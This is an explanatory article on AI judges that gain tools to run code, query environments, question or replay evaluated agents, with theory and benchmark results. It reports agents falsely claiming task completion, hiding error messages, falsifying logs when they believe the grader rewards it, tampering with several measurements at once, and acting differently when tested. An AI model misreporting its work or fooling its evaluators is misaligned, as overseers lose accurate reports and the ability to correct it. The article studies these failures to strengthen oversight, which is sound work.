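# Giving AI evaluators tools: running code, inspecting the environment and questioning the evaluated agent

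## What an evaluator can see, and what tools add

An AI evaluator, or judge, is an AI system that gives a verdict on the work or conduct of another AI system. The verdict may be a score, a pass or fail, a preference between two answers or a written critique. Developers turned to such judges because the older methods had limits. People grade well, but they are slow and costly and disagree with one another. Automatic metrics that count matching words need a reference answer and work poorly on open-ended tasks. A large language model can follow written grading instructions and repeat the job as often as needed. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now use these verdicts to compare models, filter training data and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Training on these verdicts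 can therefore pass a judge's mistakes on to the next model.

The first AI judges only read the work they evaluated. That works for a summary or an essay, where the text is the whole work. It works less well for an agent, an AI system that acts in steps and uses tools such as a browser or a database. An agent's transcript is the written record of its messages, tool calls and tool results, and much of what matters happens outside it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Researchers responded by giving judges their own tools. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) traces the path from single judges, through panels of models that debate a verdict, to "agent-as-a-judge", Zhuge and colleagues' name for a judge that inspects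 another agent's work step by step.

### The 412 missing customers

Suppose a company tells an agent to remove duplicate customers from its database, and the agent reports that it removed 412. A transcript-only judge, which cannot gather evidence beyond what it is given, sees the instruction, the delete command, the database output "412 rows deleted" and a confident closing message. All of this could look fine even if the database discarded the change when the connection closed. The agent may also have merged two different people named Maria Lopez, or missed real duplicates because someone typed an email address in two ways. Old orders may now point to customers who no longer exist.

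The case is invented, but agents do report work they have not done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 customer-service runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a program compares the system's final state with the required one. Among failed runs, the agent still claimed completion in 45% of airline cases and 47% of retail cases, but in only 3% of telecom cases, where a simulated user could check the state independently. Advani then had five judge models read a sample of runs under several prompts. The judges relied on confident closing language, and none scored above 0.65 on AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true success (0.5 is guessing).

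Missing evidence doesn't explain all of this, because the transcripts contained usable clues that the judges read badly. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, reached 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. Such clues still fall far short of confirming that a particular refund went through.

Newer agents also overclaim, though perhaps less often. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to control a robot, the system running Astra wrongly claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts. Two systems running Opus did so in 34.2% and 26.8% of theirs.

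### Two definitions

You and colleagues write the fixed judge as a single function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the work being judged (such as an answer or a transcript), C is the accompanying context (such as a grading rubric or a reference answer), and ŷ is the verdict. The judge can use only x, C and what its model learned in training.

The agentic judge is a loop:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ),  oₜ = Ω(aₜ),  sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ),  ŷ = g(s_T)

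The state sₜ holds the work, the initial context and everything the judge has found up to step t. A policy π picks the next action aₜ based on that state. Ω carries out the action and returns an observation oₜ, and u updates the state with that observation. When checking stops at step T, the function g turns the final state into a verdict. In the customer database example, s₀ is the instruction plus the transcript. The first action might be a query that counts email addresses appearing more than once. If the query returns 37, the judge looks at a few of those addresses and bases its verdict on what it finds.

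The policy can be a fixed list of checks or can change as results arrive. The definition doesn't require tools. A second judge that re-examines the first judge's reasoning qualifies, even though it adds no new facts about the database, but polling the same judge five times and taking a vote does not. A tool-using judge is the narrower case in which the judge can make its own checks before it decides, and so obtain information that x and C did not contain.

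### Three ways to lack a fact

An observational gap is a fact that the evaluator needs for its verdict but isn't shown, such as whether a deletion persisted in the database. A more capable evaluator reading the same transcript still can't see that fact, though it may guess it more accurately.

With a perceptual gap, the fact is there in an image, screen or scene, and the evaluator fails to make it out. Picture a judge looking at a screenshot of the customer list and missing the small icon that shows a filter is on, so that half the rows are out of sight. Access to the picture does not cure this by itself. *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (2026) gives the example of a model that cut out the correct region of an image and still could not name the colour of the logo in it. *VL-RewardBench* (2024) found that judges of image-based answers erred most on basic perception: GPT-4o-mini was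 wrong on 67.9% of the tasks about whether an object was present, while the average error rate on reasoning tasks was 41.8%. Those models are old now, but the problem has outlived them. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles and put 53% down to perception, with 21% of all failures coming from a missed decisive cue. (These models were answering questions rather than judging, so the evidence about judges is indirect.)

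A judge may also lack the knowledge it needs. You et al. give the example of a medical report that states a drug dosage. The judge can read the whole report and may still not know whether the dosage matches current prescribing information. They treat this and the unseen environment as two forms of the same limit, since in both cases x and C lack the evidence. The remedies differ, though, because a web search can settle the dosage but will reveal nothing about a private customer table. *PhysBench* (2025), which tests models on the physical world, also counts perception errors separately from lack of knowledge.

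Some failures that look like one of these gaps have a different cause. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) showed a judge a photograph of a park bench and two answers to the question of the park's name. One answer correctly said that the name was not visible, and the other invented a name and claimed it was on the bench. The judge preferred the second answer. When asked the question directly, the same model replied that the name could not be determined from the image. Across the judges they tested, removing the image lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on one benchmark and less than 5 on another. A judge like this has the fact and can make it out but gives it too little weight, so more access would not obviously help.

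### Four affordances

An affordance is something the evaluator can do. The four that matter most for judging agents all mainly address the observational gap, but different parts of it.

*Running code* is the most familiar tool. The judge runs the agent's program, or writes and runs tests, to learn how the program behaves, which it cannot reliably learn by reading the source.

*Querying or operating the environment* gives access to the environment state, meaning the files, databases, screens and running programs that the agent's actions have changed. Querying only reads the state, while operating means clicking, typing and submitting as a user would. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-executed agents' recorded actions to rebuild the final state of each task, then let the judge inspect folders, a Postgres database or office documents on a live screen. *SCOUT* (2026) instructs its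 probing judge to decide from the final state on screen or on disk, whether or not it saw the agent do the work. A query can also get around a perceptual gap, because a row count comes back as text instead of pixels. A street scene can't be queried this way, so the judge needs better perception. *VIABLE* (2026), which concerns assistance for visually impaired people, equips its judge with object detection, depth estimation and tracking.

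*Cross-examination* means asking the evaluated agent follow-up questions and checking its answers against each other or against evidence. It is meant to uncover facts that no file records, such as which rule the agent followed or what it knew when it acted. Its weakness is that the answers come from the agent being judged. A judge can also provoke behaviour instead of asking about it. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge inspects the scene, plans a situation that would test the agent, brings that situation about, and bases its decision on what the agent does.

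*Replay* reruns all or part of a recorded run to restore or vary its state. *Resampling* has the agent produce its next action or answer again from the same starting point. Both give the evaluator information that a single finished run cannot, such as whether a success was luck. Anthropic notes that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will succeed in three out of three only about 42% of the time.

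Applied to the customer database, the checks might go as follows.

| What the judge does | Possible finding | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the transcript | The database returned "412 rows deleted" | Whether the change lasted, and whether the 412 were duplicates |
| Runs the agent's matching script on a small test table | The script merges two people who share a name | Whether any such pair existed in the real table |
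| Queries the live database | 37 email addresses still appear twice, and 60 orders have no customer | The content of the deleted rows |
| Questions the agent | It claims to have matched on email, though its script matched on name | Whether the mismatch is a slip or a cover story |
| Restores the backup and replays the commands | 25 of the 412 rows belonged to different people | Whether the agent would make the same mistake again |
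| Has the agent redo the job from the backup several times | It deletes 412, then 398, then 701 | Which of those runs, if any, was right |

For the row about the live database, a query alone does not settle everything, because a deletion also removes the evidence of what was deleted. The judge needs the state both before and after the run, which here means a backup or a replay.

You et al. classify judges' tools along three axes. The first is the interface. In a hand-coded set of 34 tool-using judges, they counted 60 uses of an interface. Code execution and search were much more common than the others, which included vision models and image operations, with translation and computer use among the rarer ones. The second axis is how the judge selects a tool. It may follow a fixed rule, call a tool when the evidence so far looks weak, choose one in response to the last result, or use one as an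 active probe that creates a new test. The third axis is function. A tool may add outside knowledge, turn opaque material into something the judge can inspect and cite, test a claim by execution, or produce an interaction on which the verdict is based.

The two schemes overlap only partly. Search mostly addresses lack of knowledge, so many of the tools in use have little to do with what an agent did to its environment. The survey has no separate category for cross-examining the agent or for resampling. Its counts cover what researchers have built but don't measure whether it works, and the survey's own comparison of scores shows uneven gains. Tools also bring dangers such as prompt injection, in which the judge mistakes text planted in a file or web page for an instruction.

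### Grading the evaluators

To compare judges, researchers need to know the right verdicts, and one source is human labels. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs of agents operating Android phones and had two to four graduate students mark each as a success or failure. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The best judge, a simple one that looked at 48 screenshots per run, did well, matching the final labels in 90.9% of cases. But the annotators worked from the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning, so, like the judges, they couldn't see what that record left out. If a setting failed to save and no screenshot showed it, the label would be wrong, and a judge that used tools to inspect the phone and found the fault would be marked wrong.

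A programmatic check is a fixed script that tests the state itself, without any model judgment. Tau2-bench uses such checks, and so do many of the labels in AJ-Bench, which Shi and colleagues also reviewed by hand. Scripts can also be wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports an audit by Chen and colleagues that found 22 bugs in seven benchmarks set in simulators. It also reports that Chu and colleagues examined 413 failed episodes of one strong agent and traced 79 to a success condition that the instruction never stated and 19 to a check that contradicted the instruction. In the customer table example, a script that required every email address to be unique would fail an agent that rightly kept both records for a married couple who share one.

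The third method is to plant a fault. A tester takes a sound run, deletes one genuine customer from the final database, and checks whether the judge detects the deletion. The right verdict is known in advance, so no annotator has to work it out, although planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The result can also be misread. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, altered one visual claim in a piece of reasoning so that it contradicted the image. They then edited the image to make the false claim true, and checked whether the judge's verdict changed with it. On a small set of 22 questions, Llama-3.2-Vision caught the planted error every time on the original image but scored zero on following the edit. An auditor who ran only the second test would have concluded that this judge ignores images, but it more likely failed to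 detect the edit.

Once the correct verdicts are known, most studies summarise a judge's performance with precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines the two. In an invented example of 100 runs, 30 contain a fault.

| | Faulty runs | Sound runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags a fault | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Judge passes the run | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are right, 20 out of 25, or 0.80. Recall is the share of true cases that the judge flags, 20 out of 30, or about 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low:

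F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.73

Plain accuracy for the same judge is 85%, which flatters it, since a third of the faults got through.

F1 also depends on which class the researchers treat as positive. Wang and colleagues count successful runs as positive, so their precision is the share of "success" verdicts that are correct. By that definition, the judge in the table has a precision of 65/75 and a recall of 65/70, and its F1 is 0.90 instead of 0.73 for the same verdicts. A judge that marked all 100 runs as successes without reading them would have an F1 of 0.82.

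## Theory: when more access must help, and when it need not

A judge that sees only the transcript cannot reliably avoid some errors, however capable it is. Two runs on the customer database could have the same delete command, the same "412 rows deleted" response and the same closing message from the agent, even though the deletion lasts in only one. The judge reads the same text both times, so it must give the same verdict (or the same odds of each verdict, if it decides partly at random). If the two runs are equally likely, it will be right half the time on average. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives this result for systems that decide whether an agent has permission to act. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) derives the general rule that a verdict can depend only on distinctions the judge can draw.

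### The least possible error

Usually good and bad runs leave somewhat different transcripts. The total variation distance, TV, measures how different. If P(t) is the probability that a good run leaves transcript t, and Q(t) the same for a bad run, then

TV = ½ Σₜ |P(t) − Q(t)|

TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no transcript could come from both. Equivalently, it is the largest value of P(A) − Q(A) over all sets A of transcripts.

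Now let good and bad runs be equally common, and let A be the set of transcripts that a judge passes. The judge errs when it fails a good run or passes a bad one:

error = ½[1 − P(A)] + ½Q(A) = ½ − ½[P(A) − Q(A)] ≥ ½(1 − TV)

A judge reaches this minimum by passing exactly those transcripts that are more likely to come from a good run than a bad one. The inequality is classical, and *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) uses it to measure how much of the available signal AI monitors fail to use.

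Here are some invented numbers for the database. A "commit" is the command that makes a change permanent.

| What the transcript shows | Good runs | Bad runs |
|---|---|---|
| "412 rows deleted", then a commit | 30% | 10% |
| "412 rows deleted" and nothing more | 65% | 60% |
| "412 rows deleted" and a warning | 5% | 30% |

TV is ½(0.20 + 0.05 + 0.25) = 0.25, so the least possible error is 37.5%. The best judge fails the runs with a warning and passes the rest, so it fails 5% of the good runs and passes 70% of the bad ones. Replacing a weaker judge with a stronger model, or having several models debate the same transcript, might bring the error closer to 37.5%, but never below it.

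The assumption of equal numbers of good and bad runs matters. If only one run in ten were bad, most warnings would come from good runs, and a judge would make the fewest errors by passing every run. It would be wrong only 10% of the time but would catch no faults.

### What an extra observation is worth

Suppose the judge can also reconnect to the database and count the email addresses that still appear twice. Let the count be zero after 95% of good runs and 20% of bad ones, whatever the transcript looks like. The best judge now passes a run only if the count is zero and there was no warning. It fails about 10% of good runs and passes 14% of bad ones, so its error drops from 37.5% to about 12%.

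An ideal judge never does worse with an extra observation, because it can always ignore it. Write θ for whether the run was good, T for the transcript, O for the new observation, δ for the rule that turns evidence into a verdict, and u for the value of that verdict. Then

max over δ of E[u(δ(T, O), θ)] ≥ max over δ of E[u(δ(T), θ)]

An evaluator with more evidence can ignore the extra, so every decision rule available with less evidence is still available. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result: one source of evidence is at least as useful as another for every possible decision exactly when someone could produce the second from the first by adding noise, without knowing the truth. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) applies this to monitoring. An operator can degrade a richer log into a poorer one, but the poorer log need not support every decision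 that the richer one does. For many pairs of sources, neither is at least as useful as the other for every decision. A screenshot and a row count, for example, each reveal faults that the other does not, so the better choice depends on which faults occur.

More access may also bring no gain, even when it cannot make an evaluation worse. Mahran shows that an added monitor improves a group of monitors only if it distinguishes two situations that the others do not. For example, a second log adds nothing if it only repeats the first log's "412 rows deleted".

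Running code doesn't fit this theory neatly, because it doesn't always add information. If the transcript contains a script and all its input, and the script involves no randomness, its output already follows from the transcript. An ideal judge would gain nothing by running it, but a real judge might gain a lot. Choi and colleagues point out in *ResidualAuth* that more computation on the same record can help a judge that reads it poorly, but can't take any judge past the best accuracy the record allows, whereas querying the official ledger of permissions changes the information available. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives its judge of AI agents' research projects a shell because faults such as wrong units, or test data leaking into training, often come to light only when someone recomputes a number from the agent's own code.

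### Judges that misuse the evidence

Blackwell's ideal judge weighs each observation by how likely it is after a good run and after a bad one. Xu tested how far real models fall short of this ideal. An assistant serves several customers, one of them asks for a personal detail, and the judge must decide whether the answer leaked from someone else's record. Xu chose the possible values to set TV exactly. With TV at 0, nine models scored at chance, the best possible score. With TV at 1, every leak was recognizable, as when the assistant gave a blood type for a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every leak without a false alarm, but the models averaged only 60.9% balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of good cases passed and the share of bad cases caught). For seven of the models, adding one sentence that told them to check whether the value was the right kind of thing raised the average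 from 58.9% to 83.8%.

Xu then returned to leaks that judges cannot detect from a single transcript. This time Xu gave the judges more evidence, with and without an explicit rule for comparing it. The figures are average balanced accuracy.

| What the judge had | No rule | With a rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run with the other customer's data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
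| The correct stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the judge had to imagine the second run, and its imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Current models may well make better use of the evidence they get, but they can't raise the figures in the top row.

Evidence from agent benchmarks is mixed, which fits these results. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports that a judge reading transcripts missed 12 of 27 safety violations. When the judge also received the complete server logs, it missed the same 12, and its false alarms on 50 clean runs rose from zero to two. In *RealClawBench* (2026), an auditor with execution evidence agreed with human labels 81.5% of the time, compared with 31.7% for a judge that saw only the output. But that auditor also received the results of verifier checks and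 a reconstruction of the task evidence, so it had much less interpretation to do itself.

### Time, side effects and cost

A query made the morning after a run shows the database as it is that morning, which may differ from how the agent left it. A colleague may have added new duplicates overnight, or a scheduled job may have cleaned up after the agent. An ideal judge would allow for such changes and be no worse off for running the query. But a judge that assumes the count was the same when the run ended can do worse than if it had not run the query.

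The present state can also omit history that matters. Choi and colleagues describe two organisations in which the same people and agents currently hold the same permissions. In one, an agent may export data only because its manager received that right and passed it on. In the other, the organisation also gave the agent the right directly. If the organisation withdraws the manager's right, only the second agent may still export data. To predict this difference, a judge would need the record of who granted what to whom, because the current permissions are identical.

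Restoring an earlier state is often only a partial remedy. *agent-risk* (2026) studies when logs can justify a change to a deployed agent. Its restoration checks compared only files, and it leaves other kinds of state to future work. A restored customer table could match the original in every row while an outside mailing service still held the changed list.

Some checks alter what they measure. A judge that runs the agent's clean-up script on the live table may delete more customer records. Working on a copy avoids that damage, but a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Xu therefore cautions that a replay certifies only the runs that took place, not how the system behaves when nobody is probing it.

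Blackwell's comparison also ignores the cost of making observations. In the database example, the count lowers the error rate by about 26 percentage points, so it is worth making only if it costs less than about a quarter of what a wrong verdict costs. Checking selectively can reduce the cost. In *agent-risk*, the log alone was not enough to settle either of two approval decisions about retries. Rerunning only the cases the log left unresolved settled both, with half the agent calls of a full live test.

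Checking more of a reply can also produce false alarms. When Xu's judges compared only the requested detail across two runs, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they compared the whole reply, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean cases, because replies vary between runs even without a leak.

### When the agent learns what the evaluator sees

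Blackwell compared sources whose behaviour stays fixed. An agent trained on a judge's verdicts can change the evidence itself. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training favours what they prefer. Earlier theory had assumed that these people see everything the model does. Lang and colleagues instead gave the evaluator a belief B(s′ | o), the probability it assigns to each course of events s′ after observing o. If G is the true value of a course of events and O(s) is what the evaluator observes of s, training maximises

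J_obs = E[ Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′) ]

where the expectation runs over the courses of events s that the agent actually produces. This is how good the agent's work looks on average, and it can differ from how good the work is.

They proved that when the two objectives favour different behaviour, the agent that looks best must show at least one of two faults compared with the agent that is best. In *deceptive inflation*, it looks better and the evaluator overestimates it more. In *overjustification*, the evaluator underestimates it less, but it does the real work less well. In their example of deceptive inflation, an agent installing graphics software can send error messages where nobody reads them. If the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, training favours hiding the errors. In their example of overjustification, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and training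 with a very sceptical evaluator pushes the agent to produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not have.

Telling the learning algorithm what the evaluator could not see restored the best behaviour in three of four small tests. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons could show how the evaluator valued the two. The problem of identical transcripts therefore also affects the objective the agent learns.

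The correction depends on knowing the evaluator's beliefs, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that the guarantee fails when the assumed model of those beliefs does not cover the true one. *RLHS* (2025) describes a different error, in which people misjudge what will happen to them after the interaction ends, and inspecting a database during the interaction would not correct it.

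Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, replace the fixed evaluator with an opponent that learns, a monitor that reads the agent's whole course of action and either accuses it of a specific deception or clears it. A fixed verifier then gives the monitor +c for exposing a real deception, 0 for correctly clearing the agent and −c for anything else. The agent loses reward when the verifier upholds an accusation. If the verifier is perfect and the agent's penalty exceeds what it gains by deceiving, then in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own alone) the monitor is accurate and the agent is honest.

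The result can still hold with an imperfect verifier if the verifier's expected score is always off by less than c/2. The scores of right and wrong reports differ by at least c, so errors this small can't reverse their order, though the penalty must still outweigh the gain. In tests with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method raised success without deception by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% in a simulated shop, compared with the strongest alternatives. But the c/2 limit must hold for every input, and no sample of tests can confirm that it does. The theory also assumes that the monitor sees the full state at every step, which a transcript does not provide.

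There is now direct evidence that some models respond to what they think their grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late stage of one model's reinforcement learning, using versions with opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. The early model broke an explicit promise in 40% of cases under one belief and 24% under the other. The gap was much larger for the late model, which broke the promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late model's willingness to falsify a log also depended more on this belief than the early model's did.

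### Tampering with several measurements at once

More measurements help less if the agent can corrupt them all. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides the standard test cases for this problem. In one of its four datasets, a short program starts with a diamond in a vault and prints three measurements meant to show whether the diamond is still there: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's description contains the word "Diamond". In a "fake positive", the program removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock and rewrites the functions that report shine and description, so all three measurements wrongly indicate that the diamond is still there.

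The researchers had simple examples with measurements they could trust and harder ones where tampering might have happened. They tried to train a model to separate real from fake positives without showing it the right answers for the harder set. One method looked for traces of tampering where the measurements disagreed. Four methods beat simple baselines on the diamond task. On the task of telling correct programs from incorrect ones that pass their tests, none closed much of the gap to a model trained on the right answers. The researchers planted the tampering by hand, so the study tested detection, not whether agents would learn to tamper.

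### Evidence the agent could not have written

The agent could have written its closing message, its own notes and any log file in a folder it can edit regardless of what happened. It doesn't control a backup from before the run or a server log it has no permission to change. It has partial control over tool results, because it doesn't write the database's reply but does choose the command and may be able to suppress the errors.

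Suppose again that good and bad runs are equally common, and that the agent claims success after 95% of good runs and 45% of bad ones (roughly the rate Advani found among failed airline tasks). A claim of success then raises the chance that the run was good from 50% to 68%. With the figures used earlier, a count of zero duplicates raises it to 83%. The difference grows once the agent adapts. If training teaches it to claim success after 95% of bad runs too, a claim leaves the chance at 50%, whereas the agent can change the count only by changing the database.

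Even so, the agent might produce a zero by deleting every customer. Roger and colleagues describe a similar case, where a function meant to add two numbers doubles the first instead and passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Independent evidence is more useful only if a bad result would produce a different reading from a good one.

Mahran makes this exact. Suppose that an agent controls one source of evidence and leaves the others undisturbed, and that the judge rejects any set of readings that could not occur together. The agent can then pass off one situation as another only if every source outside its control reads the same in both. For example, suppose the judge has the agent's report and the server's row count. Deleting 387 duplicates and 25 genuine customers gives the same count as deleting 412 duplicates, so the agent can falsely report that it deleted only duplicates. If it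 deleted 701 rows, the count would contradict a report of 412. Comparing the table with the earlier backup would also expose the 25 deleted customers. A judge that reads all three sources but never checks them against each other loses this protection.

### How many real runs are indistinguishable?

This question can't be answered from theory, because TV depends on what real agents do and what their tools record. Measurements give only a lower bound on TV. If a judge has a balanced accuracy of 80%, TV is at least 0.6, since no judge could score that well if TV were lower. A score of 50% shows nothing about TV, because the judge may have overlooked usable clues, as the judges in Advani's study did.

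Researchers can construct runs that are provably indistinguishable, but this doesn't show how often such runs occur in real use. The construction can also fail, as it did in an early version of Xu's benchmark. Two leading models judged all 40 scenarios undecidable from one transcript, but a simple statistical test then found that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. A judge could therefore beat chance by distrusting large values.

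A frequency measured on one agent may not hold for its successor either. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a judge's error rate can change when developers update an agent: the new version may succeed on tasks whose solutions are harder to recognise, or the judge may err differently on the new version's work even when the tasks are the same. The frequency can also depend on the agent's tools. If the database tool in the running example printed whether each change had been committed, a lost deletion would no longer produce the same transcript as one that lasted.

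## Controlled comparisons on written answers, code and mathematics

The simplest way to measure what a tool adds is to have the same judge grade the same work with and without it. This works well for finished answers, such as essays, programs and solutions to equations, because they don't change while the judge examines them and there is no database to restore before the second grading. Tools help in different ways, however. A web search can give the judge new facts, while running a program mostly helps the judge avoid mistakes in working something out.

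### Search, code execution and a mathematics checker

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, added three tools to existing AI judges. Each judge sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Its score is the share of its choices that match the known right answer, so guessing would score about 50%.

The system first decides which tools to use by having a language model respond to set questions about each of the two answers, such as whether the text involves arithmetic that may benefit from careful checking. If no tool looks useful, the system passes the pair to an ordinary judge without tools. If tools look useful for only one answer, it chooses at random between the ordinary judge and the tools.

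It then runs each chosen tool on each answer. The fact checker splits the answer into single claims, rewrites each one to make sense by itself, and searches the web up to three times per claim. In one pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one answer says the tower has nine storeys and the other says eight, a difference that a search can settle. The code tool sends the answer to OpenAI's code interpreter, where a model can write tests, run them and draw a conclusion. The mathematics checker uses the same interpreter with instructions to check calculations. The researchers added it because the general code tool had not worked well on mathematics in early trials.

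Finally, a language model reads the prompt, the two answers and the tool reports, then chooses an answer and gives its reasons. The table shows some of the results. The "short prompt" asks the judge only which answer is better, while the "detailed prompt" also asks it to write its own answer first.

| Pairs | Ordinary judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (100 pairs) | GPT-4o, short prompt | 63% | 81% |
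| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming (310 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo, short prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH problems (483 pairs) | GPT-4o, short prompt | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| RewardMATH problems | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 87.9% | 92.6% |

For the factual answers, the researchers took pairs of similar texts and planted one to three errors in one of them. Search looks very useful if the comparison is with the short prompt, and close to useless if it is with the detailed one, where the gain comes to about two pairs out of 100. Better instructions alone took GPT-4o from 63% to 78%. The scores with tools are nearly equal because the system sent almost all of these pairs to the fact checker, so the ordinary judge's prompt hardly mattered any more. (Human annotators who chose a side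 agreed with the right answer 77% of the time.)

The largest gain was in programming, but the ordinary judges did worse than guessing there, with scores from 26% to 42%. Each pair set a correct reference solution against a failed attempt by GPT-4, and the judges tended to prefer GPT-4's code, possibly because models favour text that resembles their own. Reversing every verdict of the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge would have raised its score to about 69%, almost as high as the version with tools, although nobody would know to do that without the right answers. Much of the 40-point gain therefore came from removing a preference for one source of code, and a judge without that preference might gain much less.

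Tools gave mixed results in mathematics. They helped on RewardMATH, though the scores with tools come from a single run. They did not reliably help on 116 school-level word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, where the wrong answers were GPT-4o's own. Judges with tools scored around 56% on this set, only about seven pairs better than guessing, and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt did better without tools. One likely difficulty is that the interpreter runs whatever code the model writes. If the model misreads a problem when judging in the same way it did when answering, the code will run correctly but solve the wrong problem.

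On easy programming tasks, adding code execution lowered the scores of GPT-4-class judges by up to 9 points. These judges already scored above 97% without it, so they could improve on at most five of the 164 pairs in each set. Findeis and colleagues suspect that noise from the execution process caused the drop. If so, the judges abandoned correct verdicts because of unreliable test results.

Scores on general chat and safety questions fell by less than 2 points with the system, which skipped the tools on 73.9% of those answer pairs. The researchers read 30 of the cases where it used tools and chose wrongly. In nine, it had picked an unsuitable tool. For example, it sometimes fact-checked both answers and preferred the more accurate one when the right choice was the answer that refused a dangerous request. The ordinary judge was also wrong in 18 of the 30 cases, which overlap with those nine.

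A further test gave GPT-4o direct access to search and the code interpreter, without the step-by-step procedure for using them. The judge did not improve notably on any of four sets of pairs, and with the detailed prompt it often failed to give a verdict in the required format. So the improvements came from combining the tools with the procedure. It is harder to tell how much the procedure contributes by itself. Splitting an answer into claims might help a judge even if it never searched for any of them, and testing that would require running the same steps with the tools disconnected.

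### Chess commentary

A study of chess commentary comes closer to isolating the effect of the tools. Chess programs can rate a move but don't explain it in words, and language models that explain moves often get the board wrong. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built a judge that splits a commentary into small claims and checks them with more than 15 tools. These can list the squares a piece attacks, play out a series of moves, or ask the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate a position. If a commentary claims that a queen on e4 attacks a bishop on b4, the judge requests the squares the queen attacks, finds that b4 isn't among them, and marks the claim false.

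Four experienced club-level players reviewed 50 claims, and all four marked 29 of them as wrong with high confidence. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 check those 29 claims with and without the tools, using the same division into claims both times. It missed six of the errors (21%) with the tools and 14 (48%) without them.

The difference is large, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence intervals run from about 10% to 38% with tools and from about 31% to 66% without. The sampling also favors the judge with tools. The researchers deliberately took 70% of the 50 claims from those this judge had already rejected, which left fewer claims it could have missed. If the sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, with the same share of false claims in each group, the judge's miss rate would be near 38%. The rate without tools might change as well, so the true gap is uncertain.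 Because all 29 claims in this comparison were false, it can't show whether the tools also changed how often the judge rejected true ones.

The tools probably help here, since a judge without them has to keep track of the chessboard unaided, which language models do badly. In the same study, GPT-5.4 made errors in 22.0% of the checkable details when it wrote commentary without tools and in 9.2% with them. But this comparison tested writing commentary rather than judging it, and the same GPT-5.4 judge did the grading.

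### A judge that learns to use code

The judges described so far were general-purpose models with tools attached. TIR-Judge instead uses reinforcement learning to train a judge to use code. "TIR" stands for tool-integrated reasoning, in which the judge can pause its reasoning, write and run a short program, and then continue using the output. Training rewards correct verdicts, so the judge can learn when a program is worth writing. Findeis and colleagues' system used a set of fixed questions to decide this.

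You et al. compared TIR-Judge with other judges on three collections of answer pairs. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects subtle errors when the style of the answers varies, and JudgeBench tests objective correctness in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The researchers used published scores where these existed and ran the released code for the rest.

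| Judge | How it checks | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Runs code while reasoning | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Plans checks and writes code for them | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| VerifiAgent | Picks a tool by type of reasoning | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Calls outside tools | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Several judges each check one aspect | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
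| RRM | Reasons in text | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
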